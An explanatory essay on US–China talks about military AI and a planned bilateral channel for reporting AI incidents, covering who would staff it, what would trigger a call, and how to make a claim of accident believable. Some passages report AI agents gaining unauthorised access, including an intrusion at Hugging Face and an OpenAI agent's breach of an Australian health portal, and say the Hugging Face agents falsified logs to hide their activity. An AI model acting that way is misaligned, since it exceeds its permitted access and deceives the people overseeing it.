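In November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California to start government talks on AI. The two governments held the first round in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings says the meeting was about military applications, while Fudan University in Shanghai describes discussions of AI risks and global governance.

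Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests the mismatch arose because Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk, while Beijing saw the talks more as one pillar of the whole relationship, rather like the earlier climate talks. That comparison is worrying because Beijing suspended the climate talks in 2022. If the AI talks are also a sign of good relations, Beijing has a reason to suspend them when relations turn bad.

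The talks led to one agreement, in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covers only that final decision, so an AI system could still produce the warning of an attack or draft the list of responses. Neither government can inspect the other's command system to see how much it relies on AI. The agreement also doesn't cover conventional weapons, such as the one that kills the fishermen in the Hoover games.

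The dialogue lapsed when Donald Trump returned to office. China raised AI with him in South Korea in October 2025, but nothing followed. Before he went to Beijing in May 2026, two think tanks that had run exercises on AI published proposals for the meeting.

In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler propose that Trump reaffirm the nuclear agreement and let experts work out what it requires in practice. They also want the talks to cover conventional weapons, and say officials should discuss potential problems in advance, such as an AI system launching a cyberattack on the wrong target or an autonomous ship colliding with another country's ship.

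CSIS's two main proposals were that both countries test any AI system before using it to support nuclear, military or crisis decisions, and that they set up a standing channel for AI incidents in national security. The tests would check for a tendency to escalate, bias against particular countries and invented facts, among other things. Leaders could use the channel to find out whether an alarming signal reflected official policy, a machine's error or manipulation by someone else.

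According to *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026), the US and Chinese presidents had constructive exchanges on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue. China had no public agenda for it, and a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing complains that this left the United States to shape many of the items for discussion.

### One channel, two descriptions

The idea of a channel came up again in September. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported for Reuters that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side in the first official AI talks since Trump's return. Bessent then met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for about eight hours. Their agenda included a way to notify each other of AI incidents, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*.

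Xi's state visit to Washington followed on 23–25 September. The White House announced that the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and had agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) has nearly the same sentences, but with "AI" in place of "SI" and the next exchange "in November 2026".

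"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respects the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference is probably harmless, but duty officers should not have to work out whether the term covers an incident such as faulty target recognition on a patrol boat.

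The Chinese list ends with a separate agreement between the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The memorandum may matter more than the AI channel for an incident at sea, but the ministry gave no details of its contents.

Bessent has given most of the later information from the American side. In early November, he said the two countries were setting up a direct channel so that either could quickly warn the other of a serious AI incident. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reports in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that he also expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release.

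Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two descriptions he gave of the agreement. One was that humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

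The first promise could require a person to approve each shot by a ship's automated defences. The second is narrower and would let those defences fire by themselves, since shooting at a few approaching boats is not a major operation. The Hoover accident could therefore happen without either country breaking the second promise.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put the agreement in a written statement after the talks, so there is no published text to settle the question. *Xi meets Trump* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for better communication on AI risks and for AI to stay under human control. It does not mention military AI or the incident channel, and it does not report a session of the new dialogue. Judging by the public statements, the channel was still a plan in November.

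### What the exercises would require of it

The crises in the exercises would require different people to talk to each other. Military officers who can order ships to pull back would have to speak after a shooting at sea, while engineers would be most useful if AI agents were spreading through computer networks. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution adds that both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

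A call about a misfiring AI weapon needs both a military commander and an engineer. An admiral can promise that nobody ordered the shot but may be unable to explain the fault, and the engineer who can explain it has no authority over the fleet. Bessent and He are economic officials, and the military memorandum is a separate project. Unless the governments connect the memorandum to the AI channel, the Chinese officer who hears about the dead fishermen may know nothing about that channel.

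The two sides also have to agree on when to call. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would probably meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. Sisson divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. The Hoover weapon fits neither category, because it was already in service and nobody meant it to kill anyone.

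A low threshold for using the planned line seems better, at least at first. It would bring some unnecessary calls, and each could reveal something about American or Chinese systems. But if officials wait for a catastrophe, they will make their first call in the middle of it, to people they have never spoken to. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an Institute for Security and Technology article on the line, makes a similar point in its title. The annual reviews under the Incidents at Sea agreement gave American and Soviet naval officers such a habit.

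The Tribune goes further and argues that a hotline without a threshold is of little use. It says the 1963 line between Washington and Moscow worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. But in 1967 the two governments used that line for a non-nuclear incident that no list of triggers would have included. During the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the carrier aircraft heading for the ship were going only to investigate.

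How quickly a call must come depends on the crisis. A call can't help while two ships' defences are firing at each other. The first hours after the shooting stops matter most, because Beijing will be deciding whether to expect more attacks. After a cyberattack, governments may have several days to make the call. In either case, a government can't report an incident it doesn't know about, which was the problem in the first week after the Hugging Face intrusion. Triolo therefore argues that both countries first need laws or rules that make their companies report serious incidents. VOA notes that Australia has reported a breach of a government health data portal by an OpenAI agent, so the problem is no longer only American.

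Technical evidence is easier to share after a cyber incident than after one involving a weapon. Captured copies of a runaway agent, the addresses it attacked and the time of each intrusion would help both countries defend themselves. A weapon's logs might show that its software misclassified a boat, but China could also use them to learn how to deceive the software. CSIS thinks the two governments can cooperate without exchanging source code, classified data or the models themselves. Triolo says whether the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

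| What a crisis would require | What the governments had announced by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Callers with military authority and technical knowledge | AI talks led by Bessent and He; a military memorandum still to be concluded |
| An agreed idea of which incidents require a call | No definition |
| A time limit | Bessent says warnings should be prompt |
| Rules for sharing evidence | A planned exchange on testing models, but nothing on data from incidents |
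| A way to support a claim of accident | Nothing |
| A line that works when other networks are compromised | Nothing |

The last row reflects a request from RAND's players. The Institute for Security and Technology's CATALINK project aims to build a resilient communications system for crises.

It is normal for an announcement at this stage to be short on detail, and officials may have agreed on more in private. But most of the missing items are work for agencies, not presidents. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' support "produces a channel rather than a process" without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up.

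### When to believe a claim of accident

Suppose the call gets through and an American official says that the weapon malfunctioned. Since he might say the same after a deliberate attack, the claim is worth little by itself, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Chinese officials start out thinking an accident and an attack equally likely. They expect Washington to claim an accident 95 per cent of the time if it was one, and 85 per cent of the time if it was not. After the call, the chance of an accident is:

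0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 53 per cent

The call has moved them by three percentage points. A claim becomes convincing when it comes with something that a guilty government would be unlikely to do. For example, the United States could pull the carrier group back, hand over the weapon's logs and let Chinese officers question the engineers. Suppose that 70 per cent of governments making a true claim would do this, but only 10 per cent of those making a false one. The chance of an accident then rises to:

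(0.95 × 0.70) / (0.95 × 0.70 + 0.85 × 0.10) ≈ 89 per cent

Even if Chinese officials had initially put the chance of an accident at only 20 per cent, the same steps would raise their estimate to about 66 per cent. The effect depends on how much harder the steps are for a liar than for an honest government. Withdrawing ships is a good candidate, because a government that had planned an attack would usually want to follow it up. The Soviets could also easily test Johnson's 1967 message by watching what the aircraft did next.

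Logs are weaker proof because their owner can rewrite them. To partly address this, each navy could send the other a cryptographic hash of its weapon logs every hour. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. It reveals nothing useful about the contents but changes if anyone alters the file. After an accident, China could compute the hash of the log it receives and compare it with the one sent at the time. A match would show that nobody had rewritten the log since.

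It would not show that the log was true in the first place. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. A government could therefore unknowingly pass on false evidence about its own AI. It would do better to share records from several independent sources, such as radar tracks and radio recordings, so that one compromised system cannot corrupt them all.

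### The case for expecting little

Sceptics of US–China talks mainly fear that Beijing will use them to win concessions, that a channel will mostly carry easy denials, and that neither side can verify the other's promises. Stokes and Remler acknowledge China's poor record on earlier commitments, including a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity. They also address the concern that an agreement would restrict the United States more than China. American officers, unlike Chinese officers, may have to explain a breach to Congress and the press.

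They reply that diplomats can deliver warnings as well as concessions. An American official can tell China in a meeting how Washington would respond to a particular act, which may strengthen deterrence. They add that the Pentagon already has a policy on military AI, so American diplomats can ask China to behave responsibly without accepting new limits on American weapons.

There is also a little evidence on whether Beijing will talk only in exchange for concessions. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Xi still met Trump and called for more communication on AI risks. This is only one case, and Xi was hosting an international summit that he wanted to go well. But such a move by Washington might once have led Beijing to cancel a meeting.

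Weak verification is a more serious problem for the promises than for the incident channel. Washington cannot check whether a person approves every Chinese missile launch, so Bessent's November agreement depends almost entirely on trust. Even if a government heavily doubts a warning it receives through an incident channel, it can still learn something to check with its own satellites or network sensors.

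The sceptics' best argument is probably China's record of unanswered calls. A channel that China ignores could be worse than none, because American officials who know that Beijing has a dedicated AI line may read its silence as guilt. In the EP-3 case, China was silent because its leadership had not yet decided what to say. The two governments could reduce this danger by agreeing to acknowledge every message within an hour, even if they have nothing to add. A duty officer could do that without a decision from the leadership.

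Some Chinese analysts want such arrangements to last even if relations between the two presidents worsen. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, says that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms suggest an effort to make stability more durable. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support. Both could be right, since a routine for acknowledging messages requires very little of either government.

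### Whether the wargames had any influence

No official or public document appears to credit a wargame with any of these steps. China's list of September results does not mention one, and neither do the White House's text on the dialogue and channel or Bessent's reported remarks. The think tanks also did not use their own exercises to argue for talks in May. Stokes and Remler cited the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, and CSIS cited its tests of language models.

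The exercises may have had some influence in private. Current officials played in several of them, and RAND's players asked for a back channel to Beijing more than a year before the governments announced one. But real events are a simpler explanation for the timing. The presidents agreed to a dialogue in May 2026, the Hugging Face intrusion became public in July, and by September the talks included a way to report incidents. Tsinghua University's commentary also cites the intrusion as a reason communication has become more vital.

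The games seem to be little known, even among specialists. In late November, Kitsch Liao, who works on China at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that there was still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war. Hoover had by then been running such a scenario for three years, though Liao may have wanted something more detailed than a think-tank exercise.
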